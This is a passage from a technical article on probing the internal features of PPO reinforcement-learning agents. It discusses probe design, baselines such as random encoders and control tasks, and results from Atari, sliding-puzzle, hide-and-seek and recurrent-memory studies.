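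Sharing the weights across positions prevents the probe from learning that the key is usually in the top right. The probe can succeed only if the same combination of channels marks the key at every position. If the probe classifies each position separately, always answering "no key" is correct at 48 of 49 positions, or 98 per cent. A more useful score is how often the highest-scoring position contains the key.

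### When a small nonlinear probe helps

A small nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two hidden layers of a few dozen units. If it does much better than a linear probe, the features contain the property in a form that no weighted sum of them can recover. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, by passing the cart's true state through a fixed nonlinear transformation that loses no information. Nonlinear probes still recovered the state perfectly, but linear probes did poorly.

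Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, measured the gap between linear and nonlinear probes in two trained world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which predict the next frames of a game from earlier frames and actions. Neither is a PPO agent, and both were trained to predict frames accurately, so the results show how probes behave rather than what PPO learns. Zhang took 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, read the labels from the console's memory, and fitted ridge probes and MLPs with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The scores for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout were as follows.

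| Layer | Linear $R^2$ | MLP $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DIAMOND, narrowest layer | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DIAMOND, a later decoder layer | −0.27 | 0.91 |

A researcher with only a linear probe would have concluded that DIAMOND's decoder layer no longer encoded the ball. Zhang attributes the large gap between the linear and nonlinear probes to shortcut connections that mix in the output of earlier layers. But a linear $R^2$ of −0.27 is also a sign of overfitting, because a strongly penalised probe would predict the average and score about 0. Zhang used the same penalty, $\lambda = 1$, for every layer, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95.

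Zhang calls the difference between the MLP and linear scores a "selectivity gap", which is unrelated to the selectivity defined below. Zhang also shifted IRIS's features along the linear probe's direction and found that larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses the ball's position, because larger shifts in almost any direction would also change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

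An MLP can also compute a property that the network itself never computed. Suppose $z$ contains the row of the key and the row of the door as two separate numbers. An MLP can compare them and predict whether the rows match, even if no part of the agent makes that comparison. A high MLP score with a low linear score is then evidence that $z$ contains the values needed to compute the property rather than the property itself.

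An MLP probe doesn't always score higher than a linear one. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of models trained on symbol sequences, an MLP scored 0.525 on one transformer layer, while a linear probe scored 0.560. An MLP can represent anything a linear probe can, so a lower score suggests a fitting problem, such as too little data or too weak a regularization penalty.

### What each baseline rules out

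Each baseline tests a different explanation of a high probe score.

| Baseline | Probe input | Labels | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | none | real | one answer is usually right |
| Raw pixels | stacked frames | real | a weighted sum of pixels is enough |
| Random encoder | untrained features | real | the architecture is enough without training |
| Agent's outputs | action scores and value | real | the probe reads the agent's decision |
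| Control task | trained features | arbitrary | the probe memorises |

The majority baseline always guesses the commonest class. Recovery expresses a probe's accuracy relative to it:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}} .$$

It is 0 for a probe that does no better than this guess and 1 for a perfect probe. It is unnecessary for numerical labels, because $R^2$ already compares the probe with a constant guess.

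A probe on raw pixels tests whether the property can be decoded without an extractor. If the key is the only bright object on a black screen, multiplying each pixel's value by its column number and summing the results gives a number proportional to the key's horizontal position. In Zhang's study, a linear probe on Breakout's raw pixels predicted the paddle's position and the score with an $R^2$ above 0.998. The world models' near-perfect results on these two properties are therefore not evidence of learning.

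For the ball, the pixel probe scored −1.31, which again suggests overfitting. Each probe had about 8,000 training frames, fewer than the 12,288 numbers in a single 64 × 64 colour frame. In the maze game, a pixel probe for nine regions would have 254,025 parameters, so the researcher should shrink the frames first or extend the search to much stronger penalties.

To build a random encoder in Stable-Baselines3, the researcher creates an untrained PPO model with the agent's settings and runs the saved frames through it. Several random encoders are better than one, because a single set of random weights may be unusually good or bad.

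Random encoders often do well because, as Kutluozen and colleagues point out, a linear probe with enough random features can recover any sufficiently smooth property of the input. In their simulation with two hidden variables, about 100 random features were enough for a nearly perfect score, and the Nature CNN outputs 512.

The drawn scenes were harder. With the fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.41 on the positions of people but only 0.17 on the positions of the smaller animals, and the gap between trained and untrained networks on animals remained after tuning. In a game, a random encoder may likewise be a stronger baseline for locating a large door than for locating a small bullet.

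The random-encoder baseline measures what training added to the features, not what the policy can read from them, so a property with a high random-encoder score may still be useful to the agent. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes PPO agents for Atari whose convolutional layers keep their random starting weights while only the layers after them learn. Everything these agents use about the screen therefore comes from untrained features.

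Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest running the regression backwards, to predict the features from the labels. This measures the share of the features' total variance that the labelled properties explain linearly. The share was 0.18 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained copy, a much larger ratio than the one between their ordinary probe scores. On two simpler image collections, however, the properties were easier to decode from the trained network, but it had the lower share. The backward score is a useful addition for PPO features, but it can't replace the random encoder baseline.

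Some labels can be predicted without the features. The number of steps until the door opens falls as an episode goes on, so a probe that receives only the elapsed time may do well. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports separate baselines for the task, the progress made and the elapsed time. It also compares cases matched on both task and time, so a probe cannot use either to tell them apart.

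### A probe on the agent's own outputs

A probe on $z$ can locate an enemy just by using the policy's preference for fleeing, as in the earlier example. Another way to test for this is to fit a probe on the agent's outputs alone. In the maze game, these are the five action scores before the softmax and the value estimate. A small MLP suits this probe because the relation may be nonlinear and, with only six inputs, the MLP can memorise little.

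*Conditional probing* (2021) generalizes this comparison. The researcher fits one probe on a baseline $B$, with zeros in place of the features, and another on both $B$ and the features. The reduction in cross-entropy estimates what the features add to $B$.

When both heads are linear, the action scores and the value are weighted sums of $z$. Adding them to $z$ gives a linear probe no new information, so comparing a linear probe on $z$ with one on the outputs is enough. The joint probe is needed when the heads have hidden layers, or when $B$ is something other than these outputs, such as the elapsed time.

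Suppose a probe on the outputs alone predicts the enemy's side with 90 per cent accuracy and a probe on $z$ reaches 91 per cent. The probe on $z$ then gives almost no evidence that the extractor represents the enemy's side separately from the agent's decision. The policy may still depend heavily on the enemy's side, since the agent could have chosen its action because of where the enemy was.

### Control tasks and selectivity

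Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech. Many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by recognising the word and recalling its label. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them one by one. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

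$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the control task. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, did not help the part-of-speech MLPs.

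A game has no words, so the researcher needs another kind of item that recurs in both training and test frames. When the probe predicts the key's region, the item can be the key's exact cell. In a maze of 15 × 15 cells, the researcher draws a random region label for each of the 225 cells, with the same frequencies as the real labels, and every frame gets the label of the cell that contains the key. Neighbouring cells mostly belong to the same region in the real task, so the probe can generalise from one to the next, whereas in the control task it has to learn 225 unrelated labels. A single set of random labels can be unusually easy or hard, so averaging over several sets gives a more reliable control score.

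For a property of the agent, the item can be the agent's own cell. The level number is a poor choice when the researcher splits the data by level, because no test level appears in training and every probe therefore fails. Some properties have no obvious item. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences, and the same difficulty arises with a label such as the number of steps until the door opens.

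Shuffling the labels frame by frame is simpler but much less informative. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the features, so even a probe that memorises every training frame does no better than guessing on the test frames. Small and large probes both score low, so the scores cannot show how much a probe could gain by memorising items that recur. Shuffling also hides leakage between the training and test sets, because almost identical neighbouring frames usually get unrelated labels.

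A better control shuffles whole episodes, so that each sequence of labels stays intact but is paired with the wrong episode. A probe can then succeed only through regularities in timing, such as the door usually opening near the end. *Refit the Probe* used this control with ten shuffles across three separately trained models. On a task of determining whether a count is odd or even, the real probes scored at least 0.9997. The control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, and guessing from the position in the sequence scored 0.500.

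Selectivity also has a weakness, because control accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, repeated the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, another language model. An MLP probe scored 69.6 per cent on the trained model's features and 45.7 per cent on those of an untrained copy, although both tests used the same kind of probe and random labels. The probe has to identify a word to predict its random label, and the trained features made that easier.

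In the maze game, features that identify the key's exact cell would represent its position perfectly, but they would also make the control task easy and drive selectivity towards zero. Low selectivity there would not count against the extractor. Li and colleagues' result suggests caution about high selectivity too, since features that make individual items hard to recognise can also raise it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, instead treats high selectivity as a sign that the features genuinely encode the property.

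Selectivity can still show a difference between two sets of features when probes on them are almost equally accurate. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe on ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6 per cent and a selectivity of 31.4, compared with 96.3 per cent and 20.6 for a probe on an untrained network. The probe on ELMo's second layer could rely less on recognising words, so it had to get more of its accuracy from something else in the features.

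### A worked example

Suppose a researcher probes a PPO agent for whether an enemy is in the same room, and there is no enemy in the room in 70 per cent of the test frames. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Probe | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 0.70 | 0 |
| Trained encoder | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Random encoder | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Control task on the trained encoder | 0.78 | not comparable |

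Recovery is (0.91 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.70 for the trained encoder and (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.50 for the random encoder. Selectivity is 0.91 − 0.78 = 0.13. Calculating recovery for the control task would require that task's own majority rate, because its random labels may not be "no" in exactly 70 per cent of frames.

The enemy's presence is clearly decodable, but an untrained network of the same shape already achieves five-sevenths of the recovery. Training can account only for the remaining 0.20, or a fall in the error rate from 15 to 9 per cent. The probe does better on the real labels than on arbitrary ones (selectivity 0.13), so memorising of the kind in the control task is unlikely to explain the whole score. The selectivity cannot be used to split the 0.91 accuracy into memorised and genuine parts, because the probe may solve the two tasks in different ways.

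The six-point difference between the encoders also needs an error estimate. If the test frames are equivalent to about 350 independent ones, as in the earlier calculation, the standard errors of the two scores are about 1.5 and 1.9 points. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.4 points, and a six-point difference would be unlikely by chance. But both probes are tested on the same frames, so it is better to resample whole levels and recompute the difference each time. A claim about PPO in general would also require training several agents separately and finding the difference in most of them.

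### Simple or expressive probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $Y$ and the features $Z$, which is the amount that knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

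$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the features, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data equals $H(Y \mid Z)$ plus a non-negative term that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Subtracting this cross-entropy from $H(Y)$ therefore never overstates the information the features carry about the property, and the probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy gives the closest estimate. On this view, "the features encode the property" and "the probe has learned the task" are not competing explanations, since the probe can learn only what the features allow.

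Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so rewarding selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, which is a normal part of knowing a language.

Their argument, taken to its limit, undermines probing altogether, as they acknowledge. A function's output cannot contain more information about a property than its input does, and it contains exactly as much if every input gets a different output. So if a PPO agent's trained extractor and the random one each give every frame its own $z$, a perfect probe would do equally well on the trained features, the random features and the raw pixels. We would then learn nothing about training by comparing them.

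Real probes have limited data, which affected the results when Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In theory, the actual information can never be lower for BERT, so the negative differences in the other six languages came from imperfect probes. They concluded that research should concentrate on how easy a property is to extract, and accepted that simple probes may show whether other parts of a system could readily use it.

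Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They pointed out that a low cross-entropy can come from features with more information or from a probe that fits them more closely, and that the score alone does not show which. They also argued that control tasks are nearly equivalent in theory to Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which degrades the features instead of randomising the labels.

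Their experiments support this equivalence less well. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16. The criteria therefore often rank probes differently, and a researcher cannot safely substitute one for the other. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless call the agreement strong, because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave equally low correlations.

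Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tries to measure ease of extraction directly, by counting the bits needed to use the probe to send the labels to someone who already has the features. One way to compute this is to fit the probe on a small part of the data, add up its cross-entropy on the next part, refit on both, and continue. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well has a high bit count, even if its final accuracy is high. In the maze game, each new part should consist of whole levels.

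*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends fitting probes of many sizes and reporting accuracy against complexity. A probe is worth keeping if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. This method can distinguish two encoders that reach the same best accuracy, one with a linear probe and the other only with a large MLP.

For a PPO agent, a practical way to choose the probe's size is to match the heads that take $z$ as input. A linear probe suits linear heads, and an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 units suits the heads that Stable-Baselines3 puts after an IMPALA network. A much larger MLP is mainly useful when the smaller probes fail. If it also fails, despite plenty of levels and a well-tuned penalty, the extractor has probably discarded the property.

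## What probes recover about the visible scene

In an early test on 22 Atari games, probes did worse on the features of trained PPO agents than on those of an untrained network. The result appears in an appendix to *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019), a paper about training encoders without rewards. Two other studies of PPO agents, one on sliding puzzles and one on a game of hide and seek, report much higher probe scores, but they used different labels and scoring methods.

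### Labels from game memory

The labels came from the Atari console's memory, which must hold a game's complete internal state, as *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) explains. To find out what each byte means, Anand and colleagues consulted commented disassemblies, which are listings of a game's machine code with explanatory notes. They verified 308 labels across the 22 games and released them as a wrapper that attaches the current values to every frame. Q\*bert has five labels and Asteroids has 41. Pong's six labels are the two paddle positions, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores.

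Each PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. The appendix also gives this as 50 million frames, which would be a quarter as much play if each step covers four frames. The extractor outputs 256 numbers, which feed both the policy head and the value head, each a single linear layer. The probe frames came from a PPO agent's own play, with a random action on 20 per cent of steps.

The probe for each label is a linear classifier with 65,792 parameters and 256 classes, one for each value a byte can take. Anand and colleagues trained it on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, after dropping labels that hardly varied and removing exact duplicates between the training and test frames. They scored each probe by F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the probe is right when it predicts a value) and recall (the share of that value's frames it finds), and is 1 for a perfect probe.

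### PPO features against an untrained network

Across the 22 games, the mean F1 was 0.27 for PPO features, 0.38 for a random encoder and 0.11 for always guessing the most common value. The PPO features scored higher than the random encoder only in Tennis, tied with it in Asteroids and scored lower in the other 20 games.

| Game | Agent's mean reward | Majority class | Random encoder | PPO features | Trained on the labels |
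|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Private Eye | −10.0 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean of all 22 | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

For the last column, Anand and colleagues trained a network with the same encoder directly on the labels. Its results give a rough idea of how much such a network can recover from these frames.

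More than half of the PPO agents' deficit against the random encoder comes from four games in which they never learned to score. Their mean reward was 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, and −10 in Private Eye. PPO features averaged 0.17 over these four games, and the random encoder averaged 0.53. Over the other 18 games, the averages were 0.29 and 0.35.

Montezuma's Revenge is the most extreme case, with the PPO features doing no better than guessing while the random encoder scored 0.68. Most of what the labels describe is therefore easy to decode from untrained features. Without any reward, nothing in the PPO loss depends on what is on the screen, and training can make the features of all frames nearly identical. A later section explains this collapse.

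The probe score alone can't confirm that the features lost the information. They might instead have shrunk in scale while still encoding it, and a probe fitted by gradient descent is slow to build up the large weights that very small features need. Anand and colleagues list the same initial learning rate for all probes and do not mention standardising the features. Refitting the probes on standardised features would show whether the information was lost or only encoded at a small scale.

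### Why an expert agent can score badly

Missing reward can't explain the features' low score of 0.09 on Pong, because the agent won every point. To do that, it had to move its paddle to meet the ball, so something in $z$ almost certainly depends on the ball.

The policy may not need the quantities in the labels, however. The choice between up and down depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle. An extractor that encoded only the difference between their heights could support perfect play, but a probe could not recover either height from it. This difference is not among the six Pong labels, so these probes could not have found it.

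The same reading fits Boxing, where the agent scored 93 points out of 100 and its features did much worse than the random encoder's. Three of the seven labels are the clock and the two scores, which hardly matter for throwing punches. The other four are the coordinates of the two boxers, and at least their relative position should matter a lot. If the extractor discards what the agent doesn't need for control, it should mostly lose the clock and the scores. Anand and colleagues report only one probe score per game for PPO, so their results can't test this.

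The scoring method also makes useful features look poor. It treats the 256 values as separate classes, so predicting 101 when the answer is 100 counts as the same error as predicting 200. Suppose a feature follows a ball across 160 pixels with a typical error of two pixels, which is accurate enough to hit the ball with a paddle 16 pixels tall. If the errors are normally distributed and the ball is equally likely to be anywhere, a regression on this feature would have an $R^2$ of 0.998, but its predictions, rounded to the nearest pixel, would be exactly right only about 20 per cent of the time.

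Exact scoring applies to the random encoder too, but it may lower the trained encoder's score more. Random filters respond to fine details of the image because they haven't been trained to ignore any, whereas a trained extractor may represent positions only coarsely if that is all the policy needs. Fitting regressions as well as classifiers to the position labels would show how much of the gap comes from exact scoring.

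Missing motion is a less likely explanation. Anand and colleagues did not stack frames, so the extractor received one image at a time. *The Arcade Learning Environment* points out that a single screen, unlike the console's memory, does not determine what happens next. But most of the labels are positions, counts and scores, which a single frame usually shows. The network trained on the Pong labels reached 0.87 from the same kind of frames. The random encoder also saw single frames, so the lack of motion can't explain why that encoder did better than the extractor.

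### A doubtful baseline in Pong

The random encoder's probe score of 0.10 in Pong may be too low. The PPO agents in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* had untrained convolutional layers and still finished with Pong scores between +16 and +20, so the untrained features contained enough information about the ball for expert play. The comparison is not exact, because these agents received four stacked frames and their first trained layer had 3,136 inputs instead of 256.

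Agents with random encoders needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero. The study links this to the bright, mostly unchanging Pong screen, which makes a random encoder's outputs lie far from zero, typically at a distance 27.5 times their spread. With the average screen subtracted from their input, all the agents with random encoders reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none did so in 50 million steps on unaltered screens.

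A probe fitted by gradient descent has a similar problem when its inputs aren't centred. It has to fit small variations around a large constant, and early stopping may end the fit before it does. The Pong result of 0.09 against 0.10 may therefore compare two badly fitted probes. Standardising the features would remove this problem for both encoders.

### The exception in Tennis

In Tennis, the PPO features scored 0.66, well above the random encoder's 0.25 and slightly above the 0.61 of the network trained on the labels. That network reached 0.81 on frames from random play, so its 0.61 probably reflects a poor fit rather than a real upper limit. The PPO score is still high for this study, and it shows that PPO can produce features from which a probe can decode most of a game's labels.

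Anand and colleagues do not explain why this happened in Tennis. The agent's skill is an unlikely reason, since it lost by 4.3 points on average. It is also unclear why Tennis should differ so much from Pong, in which players also hit a ball past an opponent. Training several agents on each game from different seeds would show whether the result comes from Tennis or from this particular agent.

According to the appendix, the results are preliminary and other policies and models need thorough investigation. That caution is justified, because the experiment supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that PPO training does not reliably make the contents of the screen easier for a linear classifier to decode exactly, and can make them much harder to decode. It doesn't show that PPO agents fail to represent the objects they respond to.

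### Sliding puzzles

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer set of probes. Its agents solve a sliding puzzle with eight tiles and one gap on a 3 × 3 grid, where the tiles are pieces of a photograph instead of numbers. The agent sees an 84 × 84 image of the scrambled photograph and slides tiles into the gap until the picture is whole. Its reward depends on how far the tiles are from their correct places.

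Each training run has a fixed pool of photographs and uses one per episode. A larger pool gives the agent more to recognise without changing the rules or the number of possible arrangements. De Oliveira and colleagues trained each agent five times, for up to 10 million steps, and stopped early if the agent solved 100 episodes in a row. They then froze the encoder and fitted a one-layer classifier to predict the arrangement of the tiles.

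The study compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. In the study's SAC agents, only the value loss and any auxiliary losses train the encoder, whereas in PPO the policy loss also trains it. The table gives probe accuracy and the number of steps each agent needed to solve 80 per cent of its puzzles.

| Photographs in pool | PPO probe accuracy | PPO steps (millions) | SAC probe accuracy | SAC steps (millions) |
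|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 1.75 | 100.0% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 96.4% | 7.80 | 97.6% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 87.8% | 9.73 | 93.3% | 1.65 |
| 20 | 67.0% | 10.00 (limit) | 80.7% | 4.52 |
| 30 | | | 66.7% | 9.23 |
| 50 | | | 55.5% | 10.00 (limit) |

These accuracies are far higher than the Atari scores, partly because every tile's position affects the reward, so nearly everything in the label is relevant to the task. But the results include no random-encoder or raw-pixel baseline, so they can't show that the features contain this information because of training.

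A linear probe on the raw pixels could in principle identify every tile by memorising the patches. Each tile is 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers, and with 20 photographs any one cell of the grid can contain at most 180 different patches. A linear classifier can sort 180 points in a 2,352-dimensional space into any classes, as long as no point is a weighted sum of the others. If the pixel probe did identify every tile, the PPO encoder's 67 per cent at this pool size would be a loss compared with its input.

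The high scores for small pools are also weak evidence about photographs the agent has not trained on. When de Oliveira and colleagues tested their agents on new photographs, the success rate was close to zero. They suspect that the agents memorise visual patterns from their training photographs, which a probe tested only on those photographs would not reveal.

### Whether better probes go with faster learning

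Across their PPO and SAC agents, de Oliveira and colleagues found a correlation of −0.81 between probe accuracy and the number of steps an agent needed to learn. Agents with more decodable features tended to learn faster, and the researchers treat probe accuracy as a measure of how good an encoder is.

Pool size could produce much of this correlation by itself. Adding photographs makes the task slower to learn and the tiles harder to decode, so the two measures would move together even if neither affected the other. It is fairer to compare different agents at the same pool size. Across all 37 averages in the published table, the correlation is about −0.77. Eleven kinds of agent appear at each of the three smallest pool sizes, and the correlations within each of those sizes are as follows.

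| Photographs in pool | Kinds of agent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 11 | −0.58 |

All three correlations have the expected sign but are clearly weaker than −0.81. With eleven points, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.60 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and none of these is. With one photograph, every probe scores above 99.5 per cent, so there is almost no variation to correlate.

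The correlations also depend heavily on individual agents. Without SAC-VAE, a variant that also learns to reconstruct its input, the correlation for five photographs falls to −0.20. For ten photographs, one of the study's tables says another variant, SAC-DBC, needed 2.13 million steps, while the other says it hit the 10-million limit. The calculation above uses the limit, and with the lower figure the correlation is −0.39.

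Probe accuracy is only loosely related to learning speed. With five photographs, PPO's probe accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than SAC's, but PPO needed more than eight times as many steps. SAC can reuse old experience, which speeds up learning without requiring better features. In the same setting, SAC-VAE had a probe accuracy of only 78 per cent but learned in 5.3 million steps, faster than PPO.

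With PPO, starting from an encoder already trained on the same five photographs cut the number of steps by 29 per cent but changed the final probe accuracy by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The probes measure the encoder after training, so they can miss a head start that affected how training went. The order of events also doesn't show whether a better encoder helps the agent solve puzzles or early success improves the encoder, because an agent that starts solving puzzles early gets more informative rewards to learn from.

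### Probes that come before the training

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) pretrained encoders on recorded Atari play without using rewards, fitted linear probes, and then trained an agent on top of each frozen encoder. The agents used Rainbow, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, so the study isn't direct evidence about PPO.

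One probe predicted whether the agent receives a reward in the current state, and another predicted which action an expert would take. Across nine games, the reward probe ranked the encoders in almost the same order as the agents' later scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.93, calculated from the nine set-ups in the published table. The reported correlations for the action probe are weaker, at 0.57 or 0.39 depending on how the scores are averaged over games.

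Zhang and colleagues also tested probes on the Atari memory labels, which cover four of their nine games. The rank correlation with later performance was 0.53 for these labels and 0.78 for the reward probe. The correlation for the memory labels was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), and the comparison is too small to establish that the reward probe is better. The results are consistent with the idea that a probe predicts performance best when its label is close to what the agent has to compute.

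Freezing the encoder favoured the probes, because the agents could use only what was already in the features. A weak probe score at the start may matter less for an ordinary PPO agent, which keeps changing its extractor as it learns. The reward probe is also uninformative when rewards are so easy to predict that even an untrained encoder succeeds. Zhang and colleagues note that the remaining differences between encoders are then mostly noise.

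### Hide and seek

*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that probes did clearly better on PPO features than on those of an untrained network. The agent is a hider in a three-dimensional arena with obstacles and sees only a first-person view. It earns 0.001 for each step it survives and loses 1 when a seeker with a fixed, programmed strategy catches it. The policy and value heads share three convolutional layers and a linear layer with 512 outputs, and each head has two more layers of its own.

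Chen and colleagues trained agents on seven variants of the game, changing the hider's speed, the seeker's strategy, the maps or the reward. They used logistic regressions on features from the middle of the network to predict whether the seeker is in the hider's view and whether the hider is in the seeker's. The table gives accuracies for the trained and untrained networks.

| Variant | Mean steps survived | Seeker in view: trained / untrained | Hider visible: trained / untrained |
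|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hider | 526 | 90% / 73% | 78% / 60% |
| Basic game | 500 | 91% / 77% | 75% / 64% |
| Faster hider, reward for staying unseen | 406 | 78% / 72% | 63% / 60% |
| Random seeker and random maps | 291 | 96% / 79% | 95% / 71% |
| Random seeker | 277 | 96% / 78% | 95% / 65% |
| Reward for staying unseen | 236 | 96% / 78% | 95% / 66% |
| Slower hider | 73 | 84% / 78% | 81% / 69% |

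The trained network did better in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 14 points on whether the hider sees the seeker and 18 on whether the seeker sees the hider. These probes answer yes-or-no questions about the main danger in the game, whereas the Atari probes had to predict exact values for everything from enemy positions to the clock. The hider also receives some reward at every step, so it did not go through the reward-free training that may have ruined the features in Montezuma's Revenge.

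The three agents that survived longest had the lowest probe accuracies for the hider's own visibility, while the three variants with 95 per cent accuracy were in the middle of the range for survival. Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate disadvantage forces an agent to learn richer features, while a fast hider can simply react and run. Untrained networks scored between 60 and 71 per cent on the hider's visibility, which suggests that the test frames were harder in some variants than in others. But the three variants with 95 per cent accuracy also had the largest gains over the untrained network.

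The change in reward or opponent, rather than weakness, could explain these gains. One of the three variants directly rewards the hider for staying unseen. In the other two, the seeker wanders at random until it sees the hider, so being seen probably makes more difference to how long the hider survives. Chen and colleagues suggest that these hiders have more reason to attend to the seeker.

The faster hider with a reward for staying unseen doesn't fit this explanation, because a probe on its features was only 63 per cent accurate at predicting whether the hider was visible. This low score is consistent with the idea that a faster hider doesn't need features that encode its own visibility. But each variant had only one trained agent, so the score could also be due to chance in a single training run.

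## What probes recover about hidden state and the agent's next steps

An agent may need information that the current frame does not contain, such as a colour it saw 20 steps ago or how quickly a partner works. Its features may also predict what it will do next. Researchers have found signs of both in PPO agents, but the evidence is stronger for memory than for plans.

### Features after a recurrent layer

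In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) use a T-shaped maze to show why an agent may need memory. The agent starts on a blue or a red square and walks down a corridor to a junction, where the starting colour determines which turn earns the reward. It sees only the colour of the square it stands on, so the junction looks the same in both cases. A feed-forward extractor computes its features from the current observation alone, so it outputs the same $z$ at the junction whatever the starting colour, and no probe on that $z$ can predict the colour better than chance. Stacking four frames helps only if the corridor is short enough that the starting square is still in the stack at the junction.

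A recurrent layer solves this problem by passing a vector from each step to the next:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_t).$$

The policy and value heads then take the hidden state $h_t$ as input instead of $z_t$. The function $f$ is usually a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or a long short-term memory (LSTM), whose learned gates control how much of the old vector to keep. An LSTM also has a second vector, the cell state $c_t$.

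A probe for information the agent remembers has to read $h_t$ or $c_t$ instead of $z_t$. The same observation can produce different features depending on what came before it, so the researcher has to run whole episodes in order and reset the memory at the start of each. An untrained recurrent network used as a baseline needs the same complete episodes, and it will also retain some trace of past inputs.

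Training works differently too. In a feed-forward agent, the loss at step $t$ reaches the extractor only through the observation at step $t$. In a recurrent agent, it also reaches the features of an earlier step $k$:

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial z_k}.$$

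A wrong turn at the junction can therefore train the network to store the colour of the starting square. Implementations usually stop passing gradients back after a fixed number of steps to save computation, which makes longer memories harder to learn.

The ideal summary of the past is the belief, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) construct a linear recurrent network that exactly computes the belief's scores before the softmax, provided each hidden state has only one possible successor. In theory, a linear probe with a softmax could read the belief directly from such a network.

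Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as training went on, hidden states became more closely related to beliefs about variables that matter for control and less closely related to beliefs about irrelevant ones. Their networks learned the value of each action (Q-learning) and did not use PPO.

### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

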